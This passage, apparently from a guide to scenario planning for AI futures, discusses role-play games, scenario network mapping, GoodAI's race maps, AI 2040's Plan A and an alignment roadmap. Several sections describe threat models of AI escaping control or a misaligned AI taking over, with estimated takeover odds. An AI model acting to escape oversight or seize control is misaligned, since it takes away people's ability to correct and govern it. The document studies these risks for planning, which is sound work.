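This is most useful at forks that depend on several actors' choices. In the inspection example, one person could write that "the two governments open talks in 2031" without noticing that each government was waiting for the other to ask. Two people playing the governments would notice, because the talks wouldn't start until one of them asked.

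The organisation behind *AI 2027* has built such a game. According to the event page for one session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, play starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Players then go through the following months one at a time. The roles include the American government, China, the company's leadership and its safety team. Giving the safety team its own player is sensible, since a writer who treats the company as one actor will probably never show disagreements within it. The *AI 2027* team found that running tabletop exercises forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are about these questions.

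However, a single game follows only one route, which depends on who plays. Playing the same game many times gives a better idea of which events come from the situation and which from the players.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the AI role-play with the longest published record. It grew out of an unstructured exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version after more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

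The game has four teams. Two play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a prepared chart. A government that uses one action on winning an election has only one left for everything else. All the teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results, using dice and scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power.

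"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the chart and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

According to the facilitators, theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events, and it often surprised the victims late in the game. American companies tended to side with their government but deceived it fairly often, while the Chinese government and its company played almost as one team. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

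The teams rarely signed a treaty to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each of them in secret whether it would comply or cheat, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Negotiations that began near the end, under time pressure, mostly failed to satisfy both governments. The facilitators thought the best chance of a good outcome came from years of building trust, followed by a treaty with strict verification.

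In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, even though many players knew about AI safety and their teams had often spent earlier turns telling everyone how important it was. Some players did pause development at an earlier stage, when stopping seems to be easier, and the facilitators recall that this frequently led to better outcomes.

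Much of the evidence from these games comes from memory, because the facilitators filled in a form about a game's events for only 17 of the 43 games. They took some care with their recollections. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who hadn't run any of the games, gave each facilitator the notes from their own games, and each wrote a separate list of observations before they compared them. But the three facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers would be. They also designed the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. For most patterns, they write "usually" or "often" instead of giving a count.

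Some of the patterns come partly from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that governments fell behind. Facilitators also made cheating on a treaty easier or harder depending on how much effort had gone into verification, so the games can't show whether inspections deter cheating in real life.

The refusal to wait is better evidence, because the rules allowed the players to choose otherwise. Even so, they were trying to win, and the session was about to end. A real company would have no final turn and would know that people could get hurt. Most players were also from Europe or the United States, and the facilitators doubt that players who felt confident in a role always portrayed it accurately. This is a particular concern for the role of the Chinese government.

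I don't expect the frequencies to carry over to the real world, and a roadmapper doesn't need them to. The games are more useful as a source of moves that a group might otherwise forget. In the inspection example, the group should at least ask what happens if somebody steals the inspection equipment's design and learns to fool it.

### Scenario network mapping

A group that has worked in both directions has two sets of events to connect. It can do this with scenario network mapping, a workshop method that Dennis List developed in a doctoral thesis and first proposed in 2005. Conventional scenario planning usually produces two to eight scenarios, each a complete story. A scenario network typically has 30 to 50, according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI) by Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), and each is only a piece of a possible path. As events unfold,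 people can rearrange the pieces, add new ones and remove those that no longer matter.

The basic unit is an event tree, drawn with the event in the middle of a sheet of paper, its causes on the left and its outcomes on the right. For V, the causes would include equipment to test and a company willing to host the trial. One outcome is that governments start to trust the methods. Another is that the inspectors miss a hidden run and nobody takes inspections seriously for years. An outcome of one tree can be a cause in another, so the trees join into a network.

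A group can also split any box into smaller parts, which is the holonic principle in List's method. "Equipment to test" might contain a device that measures what the chips are doing, a way to show that nobody has tampered with it, and a way to keep the company's secrets out of the results. The group can wait to split the box until somebody doubts it.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, adapted the method to AI research. A 2009 workshop had tried to draw a single road to AGI and had ended up with something more like a mountain with many ways up, so they wanted a map that could hold many intersecting paths. They recommend 15 to 20 experts, and at least 10. The work takes four "half-day" sessions, which add up to about 16 hours and fit into two long days:

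| Session | What the experts do |
|---|---|
| 1, about 3 hours | List the technologies and recent milestones behind current AI, vote on the most important, and make event trees for them |
| 2, about 5 hours | Describe different visions of AGI, then split up to work forwards from today and backwards from the visions |
| 3, about 5 hours | Connect the trees, remove what seems unimportant, and find the gaps |
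| 4, about 3 hours | Agree on the final map and add milestones |

The two directions first meet in the second session. One group asks which technologies are likely to develop from those that exist now, and the other asks which technologies would lead to each vision of AGI. Both put their answers on the same wall, where the experts merge the duplicates. A technology that both groups name is a possible meeting point. In the third session, the facilitator helps the experts connect the trees with coloured ribbon, which shows where there are gaps they can't connect. Small groups, ideally of three to five people, then each make event trees for one gap and paste them into it.

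The voting is a weakness because a route that only one expert has thought of will get few stickers, however good it is. Yet Gruetzemacher and Paradice hope the method will reveal things that experts miss on their own, and they encourage bold suggestions because the group can remove irrelevant ones later. A group could keep unpopular boxes on a separate sheet and review them before finishing the map.

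The ribbon also needs labels. A link in the network means that one thing helps cause another, but without labels, the links look the same on the wall whether an event needs all its causes or just one of them. Suppose an event has three independent causes, each with a 50 percent chance of happening. If it needs all three, its chance is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If any one is enough, its chance is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

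Gruetzemacher and Paradice tried their version in one development workshop with early-career AGI researchers and used the experience to design the process. They recommended more such workshops and noted that a complete manual would need further research. No map made with the AGI version seems to have appeared since. List's original method has been used more widely. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe an adaptation for sustainability as widely used, but this is weak evidence that the method can map AI research, where experts disagree about what the end point is.

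### Where the forward path runs out

The inspection group can now continue from the end of 2028. In 2029, American officials begin inspecting very large runs. A company agrees to let them try the new equipment in a working data centre, but its lawyers insist that the operators describe every run in advance. In 2030 the officials confirm that every description is correct, but V has not happened because nobody has tried to hide anything.

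L has happened on time, because both countries now have national inspection laws, but it doesn't help. The American government can now open private data centres, but only to its own officials, and the secrecy clause stops them from sharing their findings. While working backwards, the group knew that an agreement came next, so it never imagined an inspection law that would get in the way. It has to rewrite L to require laws that let foreign inspectors in.

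By 2031, each government knows much more about its own companies' runs but hardly anything more about the other country's. American officials who wanted mutual inspection would have to ask Congress to change the law and then rely on equipment that has never detected a violation. Chinese officials would have to trust a device that American engineers built. Neither side proposes anything, and 2032 ends without an agreement.

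| Milestone | Needed by, working backwards | What exists by then, working forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment to test | 2028 | A laboratory prototype |
| V | 2030 | A test in which nobody hid a run |
| L, rewritten | 2030 | Laws that admit only each country's own inspectors |
| A reason for both governments to want a deal | Before 2032 | None |
| A | 2032 | No agreement |

The forward path therefore does not reach A, and the group can divide up the gaps among smaller groups. One takes the missing trial. It suggests using a data centre in a third country, which avoids both the United States' and China's inspection laws. The operators would hide some runs, and inspectors from both countries would look for them with equipment that either side may take apart. If the organisers start in 2029, once the prototype has left the laboratory, they might hold the trial in 2031.

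A milestone's slack is the date the route needs it minus the earliest date the forward path can deliver it. V is needed by 2030 but can't be ready before 2031, so its slack is minus one year. If the later steps take as long as planned, A slips to 2033 and E to 2036. The group could recover the lost year by training inspectors while the diplomats are still negotiating.

A second small group works on a harder gap, the missing reason for a deal. An accident might frighten both governments, or one of them might nearly act on a false rumour about a secret training run. Either event could be enough, but nobody can schedule them, so the group can't calculate an earliest date or any slack for this gap. The governments might also not become frightened until 2034, and would then have to negotiate in the kind of hurry that usually ended badly in Intelligence Rising.

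The forward path comes closer to the group's other route, in which the American government invites Chinese inspectors to a single run and asks for an invitation in return. A false rumour would be reason enough for one visit, because the government would want to disprove it. By 2031 the government would also have officials who knew how to conduct an inspection. The secrecy clause would still block the visit unless it had an exception for visits the government arranges. Somebody would have to ask for that exception while Congress was drafting the bill, in 2027 on this path.

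## What roadmaps of AI futures have been made?

The inspection example is invented, but a few organisations have published maps of this kind that are detailed enough to check step by step. GoodAI and its AI Roadmap Institute made theirs in 2017 and 2018, and the Foresight Institute published two in 2025. In July 2026, the team behind *AI 2027* published a plan in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, much as the invented group hoped they would by 2035.

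### Two ways to draw a race

On 29 May 2017, six people, four of whom worked for GoodAI, met at the company's Prague office to discuss how to keep research on general AI from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy sooner. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) presents two ways of drawing such a race.

One roadmap format is a single line of successive states of affairs, read from top to bottom, with no forks. Around each state, the mapmakers place the actors, actions and risk factors that matter most at that point. They used this format for the years before anyone has AGI.

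The other kind of roadmap is a network in which each box is a state of the world and each arrow is a decision by, for example, a company, a government or a rogue actor. GoodAI made one that begins when an imaginary company, C1, becomes the first to develop AGI.

GoodAI drew the C1 map before the workshop, and it doesn't fit the discussion very well. The participants mostly talked about the period before AGI, because they wanted to prevent a race rather than deal with its results. But on the map with the forks, AGI already exists at C1, so the decisions they most wanted to influence have already been made.

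The participants also found that a map with near-term milestones looks very different from a long-term one. Afanasjeva and colleagues ask what a map should look like if there is a 25 percent chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75 percent chance that it takes between 15 and 400 years. They leave the question open, but point out that false alarms could damage trust between developers, safety researchers and investors, who might then underestimate the danger when AGI is close.

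A second workshop, in Tokyo that October, brought together 14 people. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership list assumptions about the race and pair each with at least one counter-assumption. For example, AGI might take a large, well-funded project, or a small group might build it with a few key insights. The difference matters for a roadmap because an agreement among big companies would not stop the small group. Some participants doubted that people should avoid the race, since competition can also bring out the best solutions. The organisers decided that "managing" or "guiding" the race better described what they wanted.

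### The three futures of company C1

In September 2018, GoodAI published a roadmap with three scenarios for C1. The roadmap coloured good outcomes green, bad ones red and those in between orange.

In the dangerous race, C1 deploys AGI before it is safe and loses control. If the AGI improves itself too fast for the developers to keep up, the result is either doomsday or a world in which some people merge with the AGI and others are left out. If it improves more slowly, people may have time to regain control.

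In the safety-focused race, developers do a lot of safety work but keep most of their research private. They may start cooperating on minor safety problems and gradually build "United AI", a global organisation whose members share algorithms and safety work. Or they may keep working in secret, which leads either to several AGIs with different owners or to a monopoly for C1.

In the gradual transition scenario, companies move slowly from narrow AI, which does particular tasks, to AGI. They may form a safety consortium on the way, and governments provide more money for people who have lost their jobs. Once AGI arrives, the outcome depends on what its creator wants.

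Here are two routes through the map, both with good endings:

| Step | Through a loss of control | Through a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1 creates AGI while its rivals are still racing | Developers work on safety but keep their research private |
| 2 | C1 becomes anxious and deploys it too early | They don't trust each other enough to cooperate, so C1 works in secret |
| 3 | C1 loses control | C1 creates AGI and keeps it to itself |
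| 4 | The AGI improves itself slowly enough for people to react | C1 decides to share the benefits |
| 5 | The AGI disrupts society, and the people affected take action | Everyone lives in an economy of abundance |
| 6 | C1 and others form a safety consortium and regain control | |
| 7 | Developers openly recreate a powerful and safe AGI | |

The fourth step on the loss-of-control route is the crucial one, and nobody decides to take it, even though the drawing method requires every arrow to represent somebody's decision. On the monopoly route, C1's motives determine the outcome. With the same monopoly, C1 could also conquer the world, keep the benefits for itself or leave Earth to explore the universe without telling anyone.

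Different routes can also share an end state. The loss-of-control route ends in "Powerful and safe AGI", and United AI leads there too. Sharing end states saves space and reminds readers that a good ending doesn't prove the route was a good one. The loss-of-control route's good ending isn't a reason to choose it, because doomsday branches off halfway along. The colours don't show this risk because they apply only to outcomes.

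### Was cooperation the answer from the start?

GoodAI concludes that collaboration between the main actors is one of the keys to avoiding doomsday or a war between AGIs. The map supports the conclusion about war, because war breaks out on the branch where developers work in secret, while the other branch from the same fork leads to United AI.

The case is weaker for doomsday, which appears only in the dangerous race, while United AI appears only in the safety-focused race. There, GoodAI treats AGI mainly as a cause of disruption rather than an existential threat. The map therefore has no fork at which companies avoid doomsday by cooperating. On the loss-of-control route, the consortium forms only after the AGI proves slow enough for people to catch.

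GoodAI also left out cooperation that goes wrong. In its description, nobody cheats on United AI, and none of the shared algorithms reaches anyone dangerous. Afanasjeva and colleagues had warned that some forms of cooperation might seem sensible but make AI less safe, and in the Intelligence Rising games at least one team usually cheated on a treaty.

So GoodAI had largely built the conclusion into the map. The 2017 article already argued that cooperation would weaken the race, and GoodAI was running a prize competition on the same subject. However, Afanasjeva and colleagues write that they often arrived at cooperation by thinking through each actor's dilemmas. The map also supports a narrower conclusion, that under secrecy nearly everything depends on the motives of whoever owns the AGI. But the map gives C1 no strong reason to cooperate, and GoodAI admits that finding the right incentives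 at each point is one of the biggest challenges.

### Two futures for 2035

The Foresight Institute thought that discussions of AI focused too much on AGI, short timelines and centralised control. In 2025 its Existential Hope programme, the source of the "Rising Choir" future in RAND's workshop, launched AI Pathways, a pair of reports on other futures. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both reports, using expert interviews and several rounds of feedback, and each lists 13 contributors.

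In the "Tool AI" future, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. The main assumption is that such tools can provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI without the risks. The other future is "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Progress there comes from the bottom up, helped by coordination technologies, and people put particular effort into protective technologies.

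Both scenarios run to 2035 and include timelines, enabling conditions, tensions and trade-offs. Foresight Institute offers them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements, so neither report ends with a recommended route. The institute hopes readers will conclude that there are more paths worth considering than they thought.

Foresight chose Tool AI and d/acc because people often mention them but rarely work out the details. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) instead positioned its five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated development is. One country could pursue both of Foresight's scenarios, since Tool AI is mainly about what kind of AI people build, and d/acc about who builds technology and for what purpose. The most important branch point comes before either scenario, when developers decide whether to keep building systems that act on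 their own. Foresight discussed the incentives to keep building such systems, among other weaknesses of Tool AI, in a podcast with Anthony Aguirre, one of the contributors.

Foresight also turned key milestones into questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. This requires defining each milestone precisely enough for strangers to forecast it. However, a low forecast for a milestone is strong evidence against a future only if that future requires the milestone.

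The questions came with a $5,000 prize for the eight people who wrote the best comments. Rewarding comments makes sense because nobody can score a forecast about the 2030s for years, while a good argument against a milestone is useful immediately.

### A plan for reaching 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation to the American government. Thomas Larsen led the work at the AI Futures Project, with five co-authors from or close to the *AI 2027* team. *Total research transparency would be nice*, from Planned Obsolescence, describes the plan as an arms control deal at the most basic level.

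*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the AI 2040 scenario, which starts in the present and has a chapter for most years. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and in 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. Without further action, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030.

The main branch point is in 2029, when the president has to choose between five plans. Under Plan A, the president proposes a slowdown, China accepts, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. They pause the training of new models until the inspection system works. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

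- slow down whenever safety requires it
- publish nearly all AI research
- let many companies and countries catch up
- keep progress reversible in case the deal collapses

In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable. They spend the next five years researching alignment, which means getting an AI's goals to match what people want. In 2040 they hand over more and more to AIs and resume development towards superintelligence. This is an odd end state for a recommendation, because the plan, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, seems to avoid calling the handover wise.

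### How the team argues for each step

Kokotajlo wants people to write out in detail how their plans for AI would work before recommending them, a method he calls "scenario scrutiny". He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans turn out to be unworkable when someone does this.

The team wrote *AI 2027* by describing whatever seemed most likely to happen next. In Plan A, they changed this rule for the United States. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten that the team assumes the United States makes good choices, while everyone else has to behave believably and may try to get in the way.

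The AI Futures Project therefore needs a reason for China to accept a deal. It argues that the Chinese government shares many of the American government's worries about AI. China is also behind, so it would gain from a deal that stops the leader from pulling away. The group in the inspection example never found a reason for both governments to want a deal. The AI Futures Project offers a reason for China, but for the United States it relies partly on the president being wise.

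The pace of the plan also needs an argument. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team sees three main dangers in going too slowly:

- The deal may collapse. The United States and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.
- One side may hide about 1.5 percent of its computing power. The team calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to become decisive.
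- Better chips and algorithms may eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

The countries therefore have to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Going too fast would leave too little time for alignment, so the team has them advance quickly to the most capable AI that people can probably still control, then stop and use it to work on alignment.

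This date comes from an argument, so readers can see which number to dispute. If a secret project needed only six years, it could overtake everyone in about 2036, a year into a pause that lasts until 2040. Alexander stresses that the team would recommend a faster or slower pace if its calculations changed.

The team also tried the plan in role-plays. Kokotajlo said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the team had run about 100 exercises in total. About ten began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of those ten, the governments limited computing power without making research public. Alignment research made little progress, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

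Those failures are some evidence for publishing research, a principle Kokotajlo had defended against co-authors who thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. But the evidence comes from only a couple of games, which he was recalling from memory. The games also started with an agreement between the two governments, so they can't show whether the governments would ever reach one.

### Recommendation or prediction?

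Readers had trouble telling which parts of the scenario the team wants and which it only expects. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything is a prediction except the main recommendations, which the team lists in a supplement. He admitted that the team could have made this clearer.

Some passages mix recommendation with prediction. In the scenario, the American government shares the wealth from AI through a "citizen's dividend". In the version that Hamamoto read in October 2026, each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032, but people abroad get an average of only $1,200. The dividend and some foreign aid are recommendations, while the small amount of aid is a prediction. Kokotajlo would like everyone to receive the same amount in the long run.

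The authors don't expect the president to choose Plan A. Hamamoto reports their estimates for the main options, assuming that each attempt begins in early 2029:

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown and verify it | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
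| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S, a shutdown of frontier AI development for at least several years, has no scores. Eli Lifland, who estimated the outcomes, has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The last column gives the range across five of the authors. In July, 80,000 Hours reported the authors' odds for Plan A "or something like it" as 5 to 20 percent.

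The table shows why somebody might campaign for a plan that will probably never happen. Each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points. This assumes that the campaign makes Plan A more likely, and not something else. Kokotajlo's own defence, in Axios' *First look*, is that it is good to recommend what would help, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

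In the scenario, the United States does little at home before it makes the deal with China. Kokotajlo now wishes the team had shown it regulating its own companies first, because an offer to China would be more convincing from a government that had already accepted some of the burden. Regulation would also give the country some protection if AI progress sped up during the negotiations. This kind of ordering mistake is hard to spot in a list of recommendations, where the steps don't have to be in sequence.

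### A roadmap with instructions for changing course

Ryan Greenblatt and Larsen also wrote an alignment roadmap, a companion to the scenario, for a world in which governments don't adopt Plan A. They assume that a company with responsible leaders is between one and twelve months ahead of its rivals, as in Plan C. They call it a very rough draft, and think a takeover by misaligned AI may be the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice.

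In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) had already considered similarly bad positions, using letters for worlds with less and less willingness to deal with the risk. He estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent in Plan A and 75 percent in Plan E, where hardly anyone makes an effort, and argued that most work should go into Plans C and D.

The alignment roadmap has four phases, which start when AI reaches certain abilities rather than in particular years. The company first prepares, until AI labour makes AI research about three times faster. It then uses its AIs for safety work while guarding against them. Once they can run both AI research and safety research, it stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. In the last phase, it hands the work over to them.

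The reason for stopping at that point is that a later pause gives the company more capable research assistants, but going even further would mean relying on AIs that people may no longer be able to control. Greenblatt and Larsen then explain what should change if the company finds itself in a different situation:

| If this happens | The company should consider |
|---|---|
| It has an unusually large lead | Pausing earlier, since it can afford to pause again later |
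| Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing its work | Slowing down early to their pace, which costs it little |
| It can reliably control more capable AIs and get better research from them | Going past the usual stopping point before handing over |
| Its leaders insist on racing and the safety team can't stop them | Leaving some of the preparation until more capable AIs can help |

They also give alternatives to the handover. The company could stop and let its rivals overtake it, then give them its safety research. With enough time and money, it could try to create digital copies of human minds that work as fast as AIs.

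A plan like this is more robust than a list of dates, because a two-year delay in AI progress doesn't make it obsolete. But somebody has to measure the things it depends on. A company can't tell whether its lead is two months or ten unless it knows what its rivals are doing in secret. Greenblatt and Larsen expect most companies would in practice go past the stopping point without making a deliberate decision.

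*AI 2040* also includes side branches in which Plan A fails. In the failure it presents as most likely, regulators approve an AI that they wrongly believe to be safe, probably in the early years. The next most worrying is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

### The main objections

The blogger thezvi collected dozens of reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Richard Ngo, who had commented on drafts, called the scenario an example of "selective optimism" because it mixes hopes with forecasts. He also suggested removing the dates so that readers wouldn't fixate on 2040. Thezvi disagreed, since critics would have complained about the lack of dates. Readers also need the dates to compare the length of the pause with the time a secret project would take.

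Another critic, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would consent because it would welcome "an enforced tie", yet Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. Both can be true if the tie only concerns how capable each country's AI may be. Whether Chinese leaders would consider that a tie is unclear, and worth testing in a role-play with people who know how they think.

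Ramez Naam objects that the plan's controls on computing are authoritarian, whatever the authors intend. Kokotajlo replies to such criticism that there would be no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and public research would make it harder for any company or president to give AIs a secret agenda. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a few people will control all the AI, but it doesn't remove the restrictions that Naam dislikes.

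Algorism calls Plan A the best blueprint anyone has published, but considers people's conduct, rather than technology, its weakest point. Plan A includes a side branch about careless regulators, which suggests partial agreement.

Tom Davidson worries about "dry tinder", the data centres that companies would keep building while the deal held and could use to race faster than before if it collapsed. The team's reply is the principle of reversibility, under which each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal failed. Kokotajlo has also expressed sympathy for a version of the deal that would limit computing power and leave algorithms freer, because companies can't build new data centres quickly.

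Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a shutdown (Plan S) instead. He doubts that people working with AIs on alignment would reach the right answers, or would listen if the right answer was to stop. He thinks the best thing about Plan A is that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to choose Plan S. Kokotajlo replies that a shutdown would probably not last, and that development would resume at full speed when it ended. He says he might switch to something more like Plan S if convinced that countries could keep such agreements going for decades. Much of their disagreement depends on how long a treaty can last, which people can study without knowing anything about superintelligence.

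Others reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. If they are right, Plan A would impose enormous burdens for nothing, and thezvi agrees that people who hold this view should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a contributor to Foresight's d/acc report, doesn't know whether they are right. He favours defensive technology because it would be useful either way, although thezvi doubts that it would be enough if superintelligence arrived.

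Buterin also suggests a deal between people who expect ordinary progress and people who expect superintelligence. They would agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and commit to taking a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them appeared within a set time. Each group could sign because it expects to be right about whether that will happen. Thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how often people have ignored earlier red lines.

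## How are several futures chosen and compared?

The inspection group has so far worked on one end state, mutual inspection of very large training runs by 2035 (E). The group assumed on both of its routes that the United States and China are close rivals in AI. If one of them is years ahead by 2031, its government will have less reason to let the other's inspectors in, and much of the map will be useless.

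In June 2026, a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a single storyline arguing that Europe needs many more data centres to resist American and Chinese pressure. In the story, the American government restricts foreign access to the most advanced AI in 2029. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, it gave Anthropic such an order within days of the scenario's release, about three years earlier than the story predicted. Weiler (2026), in a response also titled *Europe 2031*, complains that the argument for data centres rests on unstated assumptions. A second storyline could have changed one of them, for example by having Europe build the data centres and then find that no American company will supply models to run in them.

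### Grids of futures

Scenario builders usually get more end states by varying strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which plans make sense. Convergence Analysis mentions the time until AI transforms society, the speed of the transition and the difficulty of alignment. Nobody can choose how difficult alignment is, but whether a planner can influence other parameters depends on who the planner is. For example, a large government can negotiate an international safety standard, while a small company has to take the result as given.

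Two parameters with two values each make a two-by-two grid. The inspection group might pick the speed of AI progress and the gap between the two countries. "Explosive" progress means that AI does most AI research and keeps speeding it up.

| | The two countries are level | One country is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Each government suspects the other of hiding runs, but they have years to negotiate | The leader sees little reason to negotiate, and the other country tries to catch up |
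| Explosive progress | A few weeks' advantage could be decisive, so nobody wants to wait for inspectors | The leader may have superintelligence before talks begin |

A grid can have more than two values per side, and the values needn't be extremes. Convergence Analysis gets nine futures by combining the economist Anton Korinek's three AGI scenarios (in about five years, in about 20, or business as usual) with Anthropic's three scenarios for how hard AI safety will be.

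Each further parameter multiplies the number of futures by the number of its values. Hua and Belfield asked whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. They explain on the law blog Verfassungsblog that experts disagree too much about how AI will develop for regulators to plan around one scenario. They gave three values each to AI's capability, its speed of development, the inputs that matter most and the number of leading developers. A fifth parameter, with six values, covers whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 futures. A summary of the research, CSER's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), also lists technical architecture as a parameter, which would raise the total to 1,458 if it too had three values.

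Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason through combinations of about four to six parameters at most, depending on how many values each has. Hua and Belfield avoided this limit by judging each parameter separately. They concluded that competition law would remain powerful in some futures and could become much weaker in others.

### When parameters interact

Judging parameters one at a time can give the wrong answer, because the effect of one may depend on another. Suppose somebody scores four futures from −10 to 10:

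| | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 8 | 5 |
| Alignment is hard | −10 | −2 |

If both rows are equally likely, AGI in 20 years averages 1.5 and AGI in five years averages −1, so later is better on average. But if alignment is easy, later is worse, because people wait 15 more years for the benefits. A government with good evidence about alignment would need the full table rather than only the averages.

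Something similar could happen with competition law, which applies to businesses. The number of developers matters a great deal to a competition regulator if they are companies, but it may hardly matter if they are governments.

### Twelve futures by hand

General morphological analysis considers all the parameters together without requiring anyone to study every combination. The analyst lists the parameters and their possible values, then judges whether each pair of values could both be true in the same world. The analyst discards any combination that contains an impossible pair and sorts the rest into a few groups.

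The inspection group can try this with three parameters for 2035:

- AI progress has stalled, is steady or is explosive
- the United States and China are level, or one is far ahead
- very large training runs start without foreign inspection, or only after mutual inspection

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations and 16 pairs of values. The group rejects two of the pairs. If progress stalled in 2029, the country behind has had six years to catch up, so "stalled" doesn't fit with "far ahead". The group also doubts that a government with a big lead would show its secrets to a rival that has little to show in return, so it rejects "far ahead" with "mutual inspection". Rejecting these pairs removes four combinations.

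The group also rules out a fifth combination, in which progress is explosive, countries are level with each other, and there is no inspection. Any two of these can occur together, but all three are hard to believe because a lead of a few weeks would soon become enormous unless an agreement held the leader back. The group sorts the remaining seven combinations into four end states.

| Progress and lead | No foreign inspection | Mutual inspection |
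|---|---|---|
| Stalled, level | Quiet years | Quiet years |
| Stalled, one far ahead | Rejected | Rejected |
| Steady, level | Open race | Inspected AI |
| Steady, one far ahead | Dominance | Rejected |
| Explosive, level | Rejected | Inspected AI |
| Explosive, one far ahead | Dominance | Rejected |

"Quiet years" covers two combinations because, once AI has stopped improving, it makes little difference whether inspectors visit. E is now one of four end states and is called "Inspected AI".

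Groups in these exercises often call a combination impossible only because no participant can think of a reason it would happen. The easiest of this group's rejections to dispute is the idea that a country far ahead would accept inspections. In *AI 2040*, the United States accepts inspectors while keeping its lead in computing power. If the group changed its mind, it would have to restore two combinations and might need a fifth end state.

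With 12 combinations, judging 16 pairs is more work than reading the whole list. Judging pairs saves work when there are more parameters. Nine yes-or-no parameters make 512 combinations but only 144 pairs, and rejecting a single pair removes 128 combinations.

The British government's first set of AI scenarios for 2030 was between these sizes. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), staff took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to 13 by testing every outcome against every other, and experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. For the 2026 update, the office separated job losses from the adoption of AI, making six uncertainties, and added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. AI progress slows in two of the five new scenarios, but this doesn't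 mean a slowdown has a 40 percent chance, because nobody chose the scenarios for their likelihood.

### Four futures from an expert survey

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses a much larger set of parameters, 14 in all, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI and the region where it first appears. Four parameters have four values each and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The paper gives the total number of values as 47, but its list and this calculation contain 46.

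Morphological analysis usually relies on one small group of experts. Because experts disagree so much about AI, Kilian and colleagues sent surveys to AI companies, universities, organisations that study extreme risks, and researchers in defence and intelligence. They got back 79 surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on how much it would affect society and security. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as basic gave more scattered and extreme answers than the rest.

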